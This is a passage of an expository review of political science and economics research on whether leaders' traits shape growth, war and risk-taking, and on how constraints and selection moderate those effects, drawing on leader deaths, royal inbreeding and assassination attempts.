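Some routes to office favor risk-takers, the opposite of what Mukunda's filter does. Rebellions usually fail, and their leaders often suffer severe consequences when they do, so people who choose to lead one are probably unusually willing to take risks. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, argue that former rebels carry this willingness into office. They also argue that some autocracies, such as Iraq before Saddam Hussein, reward people who are unusually ready to use violence. Such a system screens politicians rigorously, but it removes the cautious ones.

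Selection complicates any comparison between regimes. For instance, the political scientist Jessica Weeks finds that personalist rulers are more warlike. The reason may be that nobody restrains them, that gentler rivals never gained power, or both.

The rewards for seizing power can affect what kind of person attempts it. During the Cold War, a successful plotter could often rule without elections. Afterwards, according to *Leaders and Conflict*, a summary of research from the University of Rochester, foreign donors restricted aid for plotters who did not hold elections soon after a coup. This discouraged plotters whose policies most voters would reject. Seizing power still took nerve, but it now made sense mainly for someone whose views were closer to the average voter's than the sitting ruler's were.

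Democracies can also attract unusual candidates by making it hard to run. *Elections, War, and Gender* argues that where running is harder for women than for men, only women with more extreme preferences choose to do it. Biographers of Margaret Thatcher, Indira Gandhi and Golda Meir often mention their unshakeable convictions. A high barrier therefore makes leaders more alike only if it screens out extreme people, and one that mostly tests determination may keep out moderates.

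### Hawks and danger arrive together

Selection also depends on the conditions a country faces when it changes its leader. In *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*, on the Journal of Politics blog, the political scientist Jeff Carter describes his study of leaders from 1919 to 2001. He used factors such as military capabilities, international rivalries and territorial disputes to estimate how likely each state was to start a crisis. When those factors made a crisis likely, new leaders tended to be more hawkish, meaning more willing to use military force, than the leaders they replaced. Doves were also more likely than hawks to lose office in those conditions, a difference that did not appear when a crisis was unlikely.

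A researcher who compared the two groups directly would therefore overstate the effect of temperament, because the disputes that helped bring hawks to power would explain part of the difference in their records. Carter's model allows crises and survival in office to affect each other, but it cannot fully account for threats that voters and elites noticed and his structural factors do not capture.

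Carter's results also complicate the idea that the threat of removal keeps leaders peaceful. Chiozza and Goemans's *Peace through Insecurity* (2003) found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. Carter similarly finds that hawks and doves behave most differently when they are secure in office, and more alike when removal is likely. But when a crisis is likely, hawks are safer in office than doves, so the threat of removal does least to restrain the leaders most inclined to use force.

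### Parties built around one person

In most democracies, parties decide who can run for the highest office with a realistic chance of winning. In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2023) study what happens under "personalist" parties, which exist mainly to advance one leader's career rather than a policy programme. They see these parties as the key agent of democratic decline. Their data cover the parties of democratically elected leaders from 1991 to 2020, according to CNAS (2024), the think tank where Kendall-Taylor works.

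A personalist party, which a leader founds for himself, weakens both selection and restraint. It has no reason to compare him with other candidates, and its legislators may owe him their seats. An established party can refuse an outsider the nomination, and if he wins anyway, its legislators may have supporters and careers of their own that let them oppose him.

However, a politician who already intends to escape limits has good reason to build a party that will not impose any, so some of the damage that follows may be due to his ambition rather than to the party. Measuring the party before he takes office would rule out changes he made with the powers of government, but not choices he made when building the party.

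Voters can still remove such a leader after the party has failed to stop him. A 2026 interview on the podcast Democracy Paradox cites Brazil and Poland as countries that have voted personalist leaders out, but Frantz warns there that voters have less chance of doing so as incumbents consolidate power.

### When an outsider wins under strong checks

A country that filters its candidates strictly may go for decades without electing anyone who wants to take an extreme risk. Its courts and legislature will look effective, although they have had little to stop. When an outsider finally wins, the courts and legislature may restrain that leader, or it may turn out that the filtering had prevented most of the extreme risk-taking.

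Researchers can measure how much leaders differ on a trait and estimate its pass-through, meaning how much a given difference in the trait changes national risk-taking, instead of reporting only how much variation the trait explains. They can also study leaders who took office partly by chance. In a very close election, for example, luck largely decides which candidate governs, so the country's circumstances are about the same whoever wins. *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2023) uses regression discontinuity, a design based on this kind of threshold, to study whether a leader's age affects conflict. But both finalists have usually come through the same selection process, so close elections reveal little about the people it excluded. Hereditary succession comes closer to removing that process, because birth determines who rules.

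Another approach is to follow one leader while the constraints around him change, which holds selection constant. Mukunda calls Donald Trump the most unfiltered American president because he had no experience in government before taking office. V-Dem's experts rated legislative constraints lower in 2025, the first year of his second term, than in any year of his first. If he took larger risks in his second term, weaker constraints would be one explanation. But he also had four years' experience as president and could choose subordinates whose loyalty he had already seen tested, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of Congress.

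## Leader effects on economic growth in democracies and autocracies

Economists have used leaders' deaths from illness or accident to estimate how much leaders affect economic growth. The timing of these deaths is a matter of chance, whereas a close election or a royal birth can leave to chance who governs. Chance timing matters because voters tend to keep leaders during booms and coups are rarer when growth is high, so growth would differ between leaders even if none of them influenced it.

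Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They left out 28 assassinations, since assassins may act because of conditions in the country. They could use 57 of the other 77 deaths; the rest lacked growth figures or came too close in time to another leader's death.

Growth changed sharply after some of the 57 leaders' deaths. China's income per head grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent a year after he died in 1976. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. But growth hardly changed in many of the other cases, and among 57 deaths a few sharp changes would occur by coincidence.

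### From changes in growth to the size of the leader effect

Jones and Olken start from a simple model of growth in one country and year:

g = v + θl + ε

Here v is the country's usual growth rate, l is the quality of its leader, θ is the effect of that quality on growth, and ε is noise with variance σ²ε. "Quality" covers anything about the leader that affects growth. Let PRE be average growth in the T years before the death and POST average growth in the T years after it, leaving out the year of the death itself. The country's usual rate appears in both averages and cancels:

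POST − PRE = θ(l′ − l) + (average noise after − average noise before)

where l′ is the successor's quality. An average of T independent noise terms has variance σ²ε/T, so the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²ε/T. If leaders' quality has variance σ²l and the correlation between one leader and the next is ρ, then l′ − l has variance 2σ²l(1 − ρ). Adding the two parts gives

Var(POST − PRE) = 2σ²ε/T + 2θ²σ²l(1 − ρ)

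If leaders do not matter, θ is zero and only the first term remains. Jones and Olken therefore square each change in growth, divide it by 2σ²ε/T and average the results over all the deaths. They call this average J. Its expected value is 1 if leaders do not matter, and otherwise

J = 1 + Tθ²σ²l(1 − ρ)/σ²ε

Their main estimates use five-year windows and give J = 1.312, so growth changed more around these deaths than ordinary fluctuations would explain. To find θ, they measure leader quality in standard deviations (σl = 1) and assume that the quality of successive leaders is uncorrelated (ρ = 0). The noise has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so θ² = 0.312 × 36/5 = 2.25 and θ is 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. If successive leaders are similar, the true effect is larger, because quality then changes less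 when one replaces another. With ρ = 0.5, it would be about 2.1 points.

Two tests check whether J could exceed 1 by chance. The Wald test multiplies J by the number of deaths and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. The p-value is 0.057, so a J at least this high would occur about 6 per cent of the time if leaders did not matter. The rank test, unlike the Wald test, does not assume that growth follows a bell curve. For each country, Jones and Olken rank the change in growth at the leader's death among the changes at all other dates. Every rank would be equally likely if leaders did not matter, but the deaths clustered at the highest and lowest ranks, as expected if leaders matter, with a p-value of 0.017.

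Jones and Olken found stronger results when they excluded leaders who had served less than two years. They found no unusual changes in growth when they repeated the test as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier. Past growth did not predict the deaths. The average change in growth after a death was almost exactly zero, as one would expect if good and bad leaders were equally likely to die.

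The leaders who died were eight years older than the typical leader in office. The comparison is therefore often between an ageing ruler's last five years and a successor's first five, and either period may poorly represent what that leader did at the height of his power.

### The contrast between autocrats and democrats

To test whether institutions matter, Jones and Olken divided the leaders by their country's overall Polity score in the year before each leader died, and counted leaders of countries that scored 0 or less as autocrats.

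| | Autocrats | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 29 | 22 |
| J | 1.621 | 1.000 |
| p-value, Wald test | 0.019 | 0.460 |
| p-value, rank test | 0.040 | 0.106 |

The same calculation as before gives a θ of about 2.1 points for autocrats, the square root of 0.621 × 36/5. The estimate for democrats is zero.

Leader effects also differed among autocracies. They were very clear for nine autocrats whose countries had no political parties (p = 0.001) and undetectable for 15 whose countries had them (p = 0.60). Jones and Olken report a similar contrast between autocrats without a legislature and those with one. A ruling party or an assembly may restrain an autocrat even when voters cannot. However, the groups are very small, and rulers without parties may have reached office differently. Autocrats who had seized power showed larger effects than other autocrats on the Wald test, although the rank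 test was less clear. If coups bring a wider range of people to power than party committees do, selection could explain the pattern instead of restraint.

Jones and Olken found no leader effect in the poorest countries, even among autocrats. They suggest that rulers of weak or failed states may be unable to change much. An autocrat may face no opposition in the capital but still lack officials who can carry out his orders in the provinces, so weak checks on a leader are not enough for his preferences to shape national results.

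### Why the null result for democracies is hard to read

The result for democracies could reflect either restraint or selection. In the formula, restraint means a small θ, and selection means a small σ²l or a ρ close to 1. Each of these brings J close to 1, so the deaths alone are not enough to distinguish them.

The sample of democrats may also be too small to detect an effect. With 22 deaths, a measured J of 1.000 is compatible with a true value of up to about 2, which is higher than the estimate for autocrats. Even the evidence that autocrats matter more is weaker than it looks in the table, because a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not establish a difference between the groups. Jones and Olken did compare the direction of the changes. Growth rose by an average of 0.4 points after autocrats died and fell by 0.5 points after democrats died, but the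 difference was not significant. This comparison does not show whether growth changed by larger amounts, up or down, after autocrats died. By a rough test using the published figures, the two values of J would differ by at least as much as they do about one time in four if leaders had equal influence relative to the noise in both groups.

Revisions to the growth data cast further doubt on this finding. Jones and Olken used edition 6.1 of the Penn World Tables, a standard source of national income figures. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, report that Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2013 with edition 6.2 and found the opposite, an effect for democratic leaders and none for autocrats. Because the finding reversed when the data were revised, it needs support from studies that use other methods and cover more leaders.

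### A test that shuffles leaders' terms

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, use every leader rather than only those who died. A simple version of this approach would calculate how much of the variation in growth goes with differences between leaders. The trouble is that growth often stays high or low for several years in a row, so whoever holds office in a good decade looks like a good leader. With many short terms, some leaders will also have good averages through luck alone. Berry and Fowler's test measures how much apparent influence these coincidences would create:

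1. Estimate each leader's average growth rate and record r², the share of the variation in growth that these averages explain.
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, keeping each term in one piece and at its original length.
3. Calculate r² again for the shuffled terms.
4. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled r² is higher than the real one. That share is the p-value.

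The test depends on leaders having served terms of different lengths. Suppose leader A governs a country for two years and then leader B governs for one. The only other possible order is B for the first year and A for the last two. If A and B differ in quality, growth should be more alike in the first two years than in the last two, so the real order should fit better. If each had governed for two years, swapping them would produce the same two blocks of years, and both orders would fit equally well.

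Berry and Fowler applied the method to economic growth between 1876 and 2010. They separated countries that stayed autocracies or democracies throughout from those that switched at least once.

| Countries | Number | Real r² | Average shuffled r² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always autocracies | 29 | 0.176 | 0.149 | 0.053 |
| Always democracies | 35 | 0.389 | 0.391 | 0.506 |
| Changed at least once | 89 | 0.278 | 0.240 | 0.006 |

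In stable democracies, leaders seem to explain 39 per cent of the variation in growth, but randomly shuffled leaders explain just as much. In stable autocracies and countries that changed regime, leaders' actual terms fit the growth data better than shuffled ones. Berry and Fowler estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth in a stable autocracy and about 1.5 in a country that changed regime. They get these figures by multiplying the share of variation due to leaders by the standard deviation of growth. If that share refers to variance, they should have used its square root, which would roughly double both figures, so the effect sizes are less reliable than the p-values.

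The statistical result is strongest for countries that changed regime, but it is also hardest to interpret there. When a dictatorship falls, the country usually gets a new leader and new institutions at the same time. If growth then changes, the test counts the whole change as an effect of leaders. This problem is smaller in stable autocracies, but the evidence there is only borderline.

Berry and Fowler also raise a possible flaw in studies of deaths in office. An unexpected death may disrupt the government and the economy no matter who takes over, and that disruption would look like a leader effect. Jones and Olken had guarded against this by moving the post-death window one or two years later, and their results for autocrats remained significant. Disruption also makes it hard to explain why growth rose slightly after autocrats died. In tests that shuffle all leaders' terms, disruptive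 transitions instead make a leader effect harder to detect, because every real term includes one transition, whereas a shuffled term may include several or none.

The test's main assumption is that growth has little influence on who stays in office. Berry and Fowler found that growth one standard deviation higher reduced the chance of a change of leader the next year by only 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 19 per cent. In simulations with this much influence and no true leader effect, the test gave false positives at about the expected rate of 5 per cent. It also often missed simulated leader effects that accounted for 5 per cent of the variation or less. Democratic leaders may therefore have a small effect that the test missed, although Berry and Fowler also consider selection a possible explanation.

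### How noise hides good and bad leaders

Growth in autocracies also varies more for reasons unrelated to the leader, so spectacular growth records there are easy to misread. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) separate leaders' effects from these other causes with a method that education researchers use to estimate how much individual teachers improve test scores. They remove regional trends from a country's growth, then divide the rest into a leader effect, a lasting country effect and yearly noise. Any two years in the same country share the country effect, but they share the leader effect only if the same leader was in power. The extra similarity between years under the same leader therefore gives an estimate of how much leader effects vary.

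By this measure, the standard deviation of leaders' effects on growth is 1.35 percentage points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies. The difference is not statistically significant. The autocracy group includes countries that moved in and out of democracy, which may obscure a difference between the two groups. Yearly noise in growth differs much more, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points in autocracies and 2.6 in established democracies.

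An example shows what this does to a leader's record. Suppose an autocrat and an elected prime minister each govern for five years, and growth under each is 4 points a year above what one would expect from the region. Leaving the country effect aside, the share of this record that one should credit to the leader is

leader variance / (leader variance + noise variance / years in office)

For the autocrat, the share is 1.35² / (1.35² + 5.0²/5), or 27 per cent, so the best estimate of his contribution is 1.1 points. For the prime minister, the share is 44 per cent and the best estimate is 1.8 points. The autocrat's estimate is also more uncertain. Only the prime minister's contribution would differ significantly from zero, even though their records were identical and autocrats vary more in quality.

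Easterly and Pennings calculated such estimates for 646 leaders who had served at least three years, and only 44 of the estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero. Elected leaders of established democracies made up 16 of the 44, somewhat more than their share of the sample. Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the largest positive effect. Deng Xiaoping was not among the 44, partly because Chinese growth is noisy and partly because the economy also grew fast under most other Chinese leaders. Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, had the largest negative effect. That effect depended heavily on foreign governments, which responded to the coup with trade sanctions that crippled the economy.

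The estimate for democracies is hard to reconcile with Berry and Fowler's finding that elected leaders fit the data no better than shuffled ones. This may be partly because Easterly and Pennings treat yearly noise as independent from one year to the next. If growth instead comes in long waves, years under one leader resemble each other because they are close together, and the method counts this as a leader effect. In their list, four Japanese prime ministers from the boom between the 1950s and the early 1970s are among the 26 best leaders, and Junichiro Koizumi, who governed after the boom had ended, is among the 18 worst. It seems more likely that one long boom raised the rankings of all four than that Japan had four exceptional leaders in 20 years. Shuffling whole terms accounts for such waves, so Berry and Fowler's result is the better evidence on established democracies.

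Easterly and Pennings have moved closer to the conventional view. Their 2017 draft put the standard deviation of leader effects at about 1 point in both kinds of regime when it used edition 7.1 of the Penn World Tables. With edition 9, the figure was about 1.5 points in autocracies and 1 in democracies, but that gap depended on the statistical method. The journal version, *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), uses a more cautious method of calculating uncertainty and still identifies relatively few good or bad leaders. It concludes that autocrats are not much more likely than democrats to be among them. This conclusion is compatible with larger leader effects in autocracies, and mainly counts against claims that growth figures can show which autocrats are good leaders.

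Official growth figures may be unreliable. Easterly and Pennings cite research by Luis Martinez, who compared official growth rates with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night and concluded that autocracies systematically overstate their growth. If some autocrats exaggerate more than others, part of the measured variation in growth between them comes from misreporting.

### Whether autocrats mostly do harm

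A large leader effect could mean that weak constraints allow both great successes and great disasters, or that they mostly allow disasters. Jones and Olken raise the first possibility, suggesting that democratic institutions might have prevented Machel's policies but might also have held back Deng or Lee Kuan Yew, who presided over Singapore's rapid growth.

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, find more evidence that autocrats harm growth than that they raise it. They studied 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 and counted the autocrats under whom growth was unusually high or unusually low. Autocrats with unusually high growth were no more common than chance would produce, while those with unusually low growth were significantly more common. Growth was no higher just after the apparently successful autocrats took power than just before, which suggests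 that most of them inherited high growth. It was significantly lower just after the unsuccessful ones took power.

Rizio and Skali chose these rulers for their growth records, which makes a break at the start of their rule easier to find. A leader selected for terrible growth will usually look worse than his predecessor, even if he was only unlucky, which weakens the evidence that bad autocrats reduce growth. The evidence that good autocrats do not raise growth is stronger, because growth showed no improvement when they took power even though the selection should have made one appear.

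Easterly and Pennings's 2020 list is much more balanced. Of its 28 leaders from outside the established democracies, 15 had positive effects and 13 had negative effects. But their method compares each leader with others from the same country. If a country had one damaging ruler after another, most of the damage would count as a country effect, and no single ruler would necessarily stand out. Both results can therefore be right if autocracy lowers growth under most of its rulers and individual autocrats also differ from one another.

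### Inflation, public money and war

Growth depends on harvests, prices and foreign demand as well as on policy, so it reflects leaders' decisions only indirectly. Jones and Olken also tested outcomes that governments control more directly. Inflation changed significantly after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democrats, and Jones and Olken found no strong evidence of an effect on government spending or trade. They suggest that national leaders decide monetary policy where the central bank has little independence. A central bank that can refuse to print money restrains a leader on that issue, whatever limits the leader faces on others.

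Leaders in a democracy can also change policy without changing growth. Berry and Fowler found that American governors measurably affected their states' revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not income or employment. Parties do not explain these results, which barely changed when Berry and Fowler removed the average difference between Democratic and Republican governors. Governors have much less power over their economies than presidents do, and none over war. Still, the findings suggest that a null effect on growth does not prove democratic leaders are interchangeable.

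Of the outcomes Jones and Olken tested, armed conflict bears most directly on national risk-taking, and they found no unusual change in it after leaders died. The result was the same when they counted only civil wars and when they separated countries already fighting from those at peace. They caution that conflicts are so rare that 57 leader deaths may be too few to reveal an effect. Their scale also records a conflict only once it kills at least 25 people in a year, so a leader who took a great risk by bringing his country to the edge of war and then backed down would not change its score.

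## Evidence on rulers from royal succession and assassinations

The growth studies compared leaders without measuring their traits, and too few leaders died in office to reveal much about war. Hereditary monarchy helps with the first problem. Kings gained their thrones by birth, so the same state could have rulers of very different ability, and historians judged how able each king was. *History's Masters*, by Ottinger and Voigtländer, uses such judgements to study 339 reigns in 13 European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries.

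### Grading rulers and their states

The grades come from Frederick Adams Woods, who lectured in biology at MIT in the early twentieth century and believed that talent ran in royal families. In 1913 he gave each ruler a plus, a minus or a mark in between for intellect, trying to leave moral character aside. He used the same scale to grade the state's performance during each reign, based on its finances, armed forces, trade, farming, law and order, territory and diplomatic standing. He judged 123 rulers clearly capable and 128 clearly incapable.

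When Woods rated a ruler's ability one standard deviation higher, he rated the state's performance 0.62 standard deviations higher on average. But he assigned both grades himself, using histories whose authors knew how each reign had ended, and he may have called a king clever because his kingdom prospered. He also built the connection into the data for the five interregna, periods when no monarch ruled, by recording the ruler's ability as a minus because he assumed that the absent monarch must have been weak.

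Ottinger and Voigtländer's *Supplement to History's Masters* reports that research assistants regraded the rulers and reigns from encyclopedias, without consulting Woods. The main assistant agreed with him on 98 of 171 rulers and gave the opposite grade to 20. The association between ability and performance fell from 0.62 to 0.46 with the new grades for both. This check can expose Woods's personal prejudices, but the encyclopedia writers also knew how the reigns had turned out.

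Replacing the performance grades with measured outcomes is a better safeguard against hindsight. Ottinger and Voigtländer also measured changes in a state's territory and in the population of the cities inside its borders during each reign. Both grew by about 10 per cent more under a ruler whose ability was one standard deviation higher.

### Inbreeding as an accident of birth

These figures do not show that able rulers caused the growth, since a prosperous court might, for example, have educated its heirs better. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding as an instrument, a variable that affects the supposed cause (here, ability) and affects the outcome only through that cause. They measured it with the coefficient of inbreeding, the probability that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. The coefficient is 6.25 per cent for a child of first cousins, 12.5 per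 cent for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 per cent for a child of siblings, if the parents share no other ancestry.

Carlos II of Spain had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.36 per cent because his parents were uncle and niece and his ancestors had married their relatives for generations. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Woods called him an imbecile. Carlos III, who took the Spanish throne in 1759, had a coefficient of only 3.9 per cent. Woods considered him enlightened and efficient, and Spain flourished under him.

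The coefficient is available for 238 of the reigns. Among these, one standard deviation more inbreeding lowered a ruler's ability by 0.314 standard deviations. This step is called the first stage, and the relationship is strong: its F-statistic is 49.7, well above the threshold of 16.4 that Ottinger and Voigtländer use. One standard deviation more inbreeding also lowered the state's performance by 0.253 standard deviations. If inbreeding harmed states only by making their rulers less able, the effect of ability is the ratio of the two:

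0.253 / 0.314 = 0.81

An increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability raised state performance by 0.81 standard deviations. The same method gives increases of 16 per cent in territory and 14 per cent in urban population. Woods's prejudices are unlikely to explain the first-stage result, since he expected marriages within successful royal families to produce better rulers.

Inbreeding might still be connected with a state's fortunes in other ways. For example, if royal families married their cousins when the state was in trouble, the next king would be inbred and would also take over a struggling state. To address this, Ottinger and Voigtländer separated the inbreeding that came from the parents' own relationship from the "hidden" part that came from earlier marriages. When they used only the hidden part and held the parents' relationship constant, the effect on performance was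 almost the same, at 0.83, although the first stage was much weaker. They also asked six historians of European monarchy whether royal families knew that inbreeding could harm their children, and none had seen any evidence that they did.

Temperament is a more serious complication, because more inbred rulers also scored lower on a measure of emotional stability and similar qualities. Ottinger and Voigtländer built this measure from the adjectives Woods used. In an analysis they call exploratory, they estimate that intellect accounts for about three-quarters of inbreeding's effect on state performance and these other qualities for about one-quarter.

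### Monarchs with and without strong parliaments

To test whether institutions weakened the effect of rulers' ability, Ottinger and Voigtländer used historical reference works to score each state year by year on Polity's seven-point scale for executive constraint. England's score, for example, drops from 5 to 1 in 1629, when Charles I dissolved Parliament and began to govern without it. They count a ruler as constrained if the state's score averaged above 4 from ten to five years before the reign began. This keeps the ruler's own conduct out of the measure, but a king who later overpowered his parliament still counts as constrained.

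| Approximate effect of one standard deviation more ability | Territory | Urban population |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison, unconstrained rulers | +10% | +10% |
| Simple comparison, constrained rulers | 0% | +14% |
| Inbreeding as instrument, unconstrained rulers | +14% | +16% |
| Inbreeding as instrument, constrained rulers | −4% | −7% |

With the instrument, ability had a large effect among unconstrained rulers and an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero among constrained rulers. The interaction coefficient, d in the equation for moderation, is −0.178 for territory (standard error 0.070) and −0.223 for urban population (standard error 0.132). The urban population result is less certain because its standard error is larger relative to the coefficient.

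This comparison helps to separate the effect of restraining rulers from the effect of selecting them. Parliaments seldom chose kings, although England's did in 1689, so selection is a less likely explanation here than in modern democracies.

But the constrained group contains only about 5 per cent of the reigns, or roughly 16 in the whole dataset. The first-stage F-statistic for the interaction is 5.3, which is low enough to make the estimates for constrained rulers unreliable. In the simple comparison, which covers more reigns, constraint did not weaken the effect of ability on urban population.

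When Ottinger and Voigtländer related inbreeding directly to territory, they found that an unconstrained ruler lost about 4 per cent of his territory for each additional standard deviation of inbreeding. For a constrained ruler, the coefficients imply a gain of about 4.5 per cent. A parliament that protected the state from a poor king should bring the effect to zero, but it is not clear why the effect would reverse. A few unusual reigns may explain the gain.

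Their second measure of constraint, the share of years in each century in which parliament met, gives more convincing results. Where parliament never met, a one-standard-deviation increase in a ruler's ability raised territory by about 24 per cent. Where it met in half the years, the increase was about 2 per cent. The first stage for the interaction is also much stronger, with an F-statistic of 31. However, a capable king might have avoided summoning parliament, which could lower the constraint score for his own reign because the score is calculated over the whole century.

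Inbreeding produced accidental differences between rulers, but neither measure captures accidental differences in the constraints on them. In England, rulers' ability and state performance were closely related before 1600 and unrelated afterwards. Parliament gained power in the seventeenth century, but overseas trade also grew, and wealth from trade might have both strengthened parliament and helped the state do well under any king. Ottinger and Voigtländer compare rulers of the same state, which removes permanent differences between states but not changes within a state over time.

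### Ability, war and appetite for risk

Ability and appetite for risk are different traits, and a clever king may still enjoy gambling. The results on war bear more directly on risk-taking. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that one standard deviation more ability lowered the probability of any war with another state during a reign by 30 percentage points, the share of years spent in such wars by 11 points, and the share of battles lost by 14 points. Ability made no clear difference to internal conflicts. Because abler rulers' territory grew even though they fought less, Ottinger and Voigtländer infer that these rulers were better at choosing wars they could win.

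That is plausible, but the conflict data record who took part in a war, not who started it or what the ruler expected to happen. Able rulers may have had fewer wars because neighbours were less likely to attack them. The design shows that an accident of birth changed how often a state went to war, and therefore how much danger it faced, but not whether the ruler's attitude to danger was the reason. Ottinger and Voigtländer compare constrained and unconstrained rulers only on territory and urban population, so their results cannot establish that parliaments kept foolish kings out of wars.

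### Shuffling the reigns of premodern rulers

Smith and Gray (2021), in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, applied Berry and Fowler's shuffling test to premodern rulers and found no evidence that European and English monarchs and ministers substantially affected economic growth. This seems to conflict with another result from Ottinger and Voigtländer, who found that one standard deviation more ability in a ruler raised yearly growth in income per head by 0.21 percentage points in six states with annual income estimates. That increase is about as large as the average growth rate.

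Both findings could be right, because growth varied so much from year to year. Inbreeding and the average differences between states and between centuries together explained only 0.3 per cent of that variation. The shuffling test often misses leader effects much larger than that. The income figures are also reconstructions that depend on many assumptions.

Smith and Gray found robust evidence that Roman emperors affected the empire's borders, especially in defending them. This fits the idea that rulers with few formal checks can change how much territory a state holds. But Rome had no emperors under a strong parliament to compare them with, and the test does not identify which of an emperor's traits mattered. The test is also less reliable when outcomes affect how long rulers last, and an emperor could lose his throne after a defeat.

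### Assassination attempts that succeeded and failed

On 8 November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Assassins choose their targets for a reason, so countries where someone tries to kill the leader are not typical. But once an attempt is under way, an early departure or a poor shot may determine whether the leader lives. Researchers can therefore use countries whose leaders narrowly escaped to estimate what would have happened in countries whose leaders were killed if the assassins had failed.

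Jones and Olken (2009) make this comparison in *Hit or Miss?*, using data on assassination attempts against all world leaders from 1875 to 2004. They identified 298 attempts, 59 of which killed the leader.

Comparing successful and failed assassination attempts works only if success is unrelated to the country's prospects. A collapsing regime may guard its ruler badly, and political change would then be more likely even if he survived. Failed attempts can also have effects. If a surviving dictator arrests his opponents, the difference in outcomes between successful and failed attempts partly reflects his crackdown, and it will overstate how much his death would have changed compared with no attempt at all.

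Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat was assassinated than in the year after one survived an attempt. Jones and Olken found that these moves lasted, but found no comparable effect when a democracy's leader was assassinated. Whether an autocrat survives an attempt can therefore determine how much constraint his successors face.

The evidence on war is less clear. Jones and Olken found that assassinations generally intensified small-scale conflicts, and they found weaker evidence that assassinations ended major wars sooner. Their sample of 59 deaths is too small to show whether the death of an autocrat affects war more than the death of a democratic leader. Dividing the deaths by regime type and by whether the country was at peace, in a small conflict or in a major war would leave about ten in each of the six groups, so a single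 country going to war would change the rate in its group by about 10 percentage points.

The evidence from assassinations does not show whether a successor was bolder or more cautious than the leader who died. An assassination can itself provoke a country to fight harder, even if the new leader has the same attitude to risk as the old one.

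## Leader backgrounds, regime type and starting conflicts

Royal births and assassinations provide too few cases to establish how institutions affect a leader's readiness to fight. Researchers with larger samples have used a less controlled comparison, testing whether leaders with different backgrounds, such as serving in an army or joining a rebellion before taking office, start conflicts at different rates. If constraints weaken the effect of leaders' traits, a leader's background should predict conflict less well where other people can block his decisions or remove him.

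### The biographies and the dispute records

Most of this research uses LEAD (Leader Experience, Attribute, and Decision), a collection of coded biographies that Ellis, Horowitz and Stam describe in *Introducing the LEAD Dataset*. It covers more than 2,000 national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and records their childhood, education, family life, occupations and military experience before they took power. According to *A Framework for Measuring Leaders' Willingness to Use Force* (Carter and Smith, 2020), about 31 per cent of the leaders had served in a national army and 26 per cent had been rebels. Only 9 per cent had served in an army without seeing combat.

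Studies of leaders' backgrounds and conflict usually measure whether a state starts a militarized interstate dispute, an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Disputes range from threats that come to nothing to full invasions. They are much more common than wars, so researchers have enough cases to compare regimes, but most disputes carry far less risk than a war.

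In *Why Leaders Fight*, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis combine many background characteristics into a single index of how prone a leader is to take military risks. The chapter *The Experiences That Matter I* (2015) also examines some characteristics one at a time, including military service, rebellion, age and education. They conclude that who holds office is critical to when and why countries go to war, within the constraints of domestic institutions and the international system. This conclusion is about the effects of leaders' traits, and it could be true even if leaders' backgrounds predicted disputes equally well in every regime.

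### Military experience in autocracies and elsewhere

Horowitz and Stam tested for moderation in their study of leaders' military backgrounds. They analysed 10,683 yearly observations of 2,124 leaders between 1875 and 2001, controlling for factors including the state's material power, its recent disputes, and the leader's age and time in office. A leader with no military service had a 12 per cent chance of starting a dispute in a given year. The chance was 18 per cent for leaders who had served without seeing combat, 17 per cent for former rebels and 13 per cent for combat veterans. Horowitz and Stam argue that soldiers who have never fought become comfortable with force without learning how much harm it does.

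They counted a country as an autocracy only if its Polity score was −7 or lower. All other leaders, from milder dictators to elected presidents, formed the comparison group. For each background, the table shows the associated change in the yearly chance that a leader with only that background starts a dispute.

| Background | In extreme autocracies | Elsewhere | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
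| Military service without combat | +15.1 points | +1.2 points | 13.9 (4.3) |
| Combat | +8.2 points | −0.9 points | 9.1 (4.2) |
| Rebellion | +5.6 points | +8.7 points | −3.1 (3.9) |

Both kinds of military experience had much larger effects in extreme autocracies, as one would expect if constraints weaken the effect of leaders' traits. Service without combat had almost no effect in other regimes. This weakens one of Horowitz and Stam's favourite examples, George W. Bush, who served in the National Guard without seeing combat but governed a democracy.

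A background in rebellion, by contrast, increased the chance of a dispute in both groups, and slightly more outside the extreme autocracies. The margin of error is wide enough that the effect could still be up to about 4.5 points larger in extreme autocracies, so the result rules out only the possibility that institutional constraints greatly weaken it.

Horowitz and Stam found that combat veterans were more aggressive in autocracies, as they had expected, but the evidence is not strong. They tested six differences between regimes, three of them with another definition of regime type. With six tests, it would not be very surprising for one to show a difference as large as the one for combat by chance. Only the difference for service without combat survives a standard correction for multiple tests, and their theory had not predicted it.

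### Equal odds, unequal probabilities

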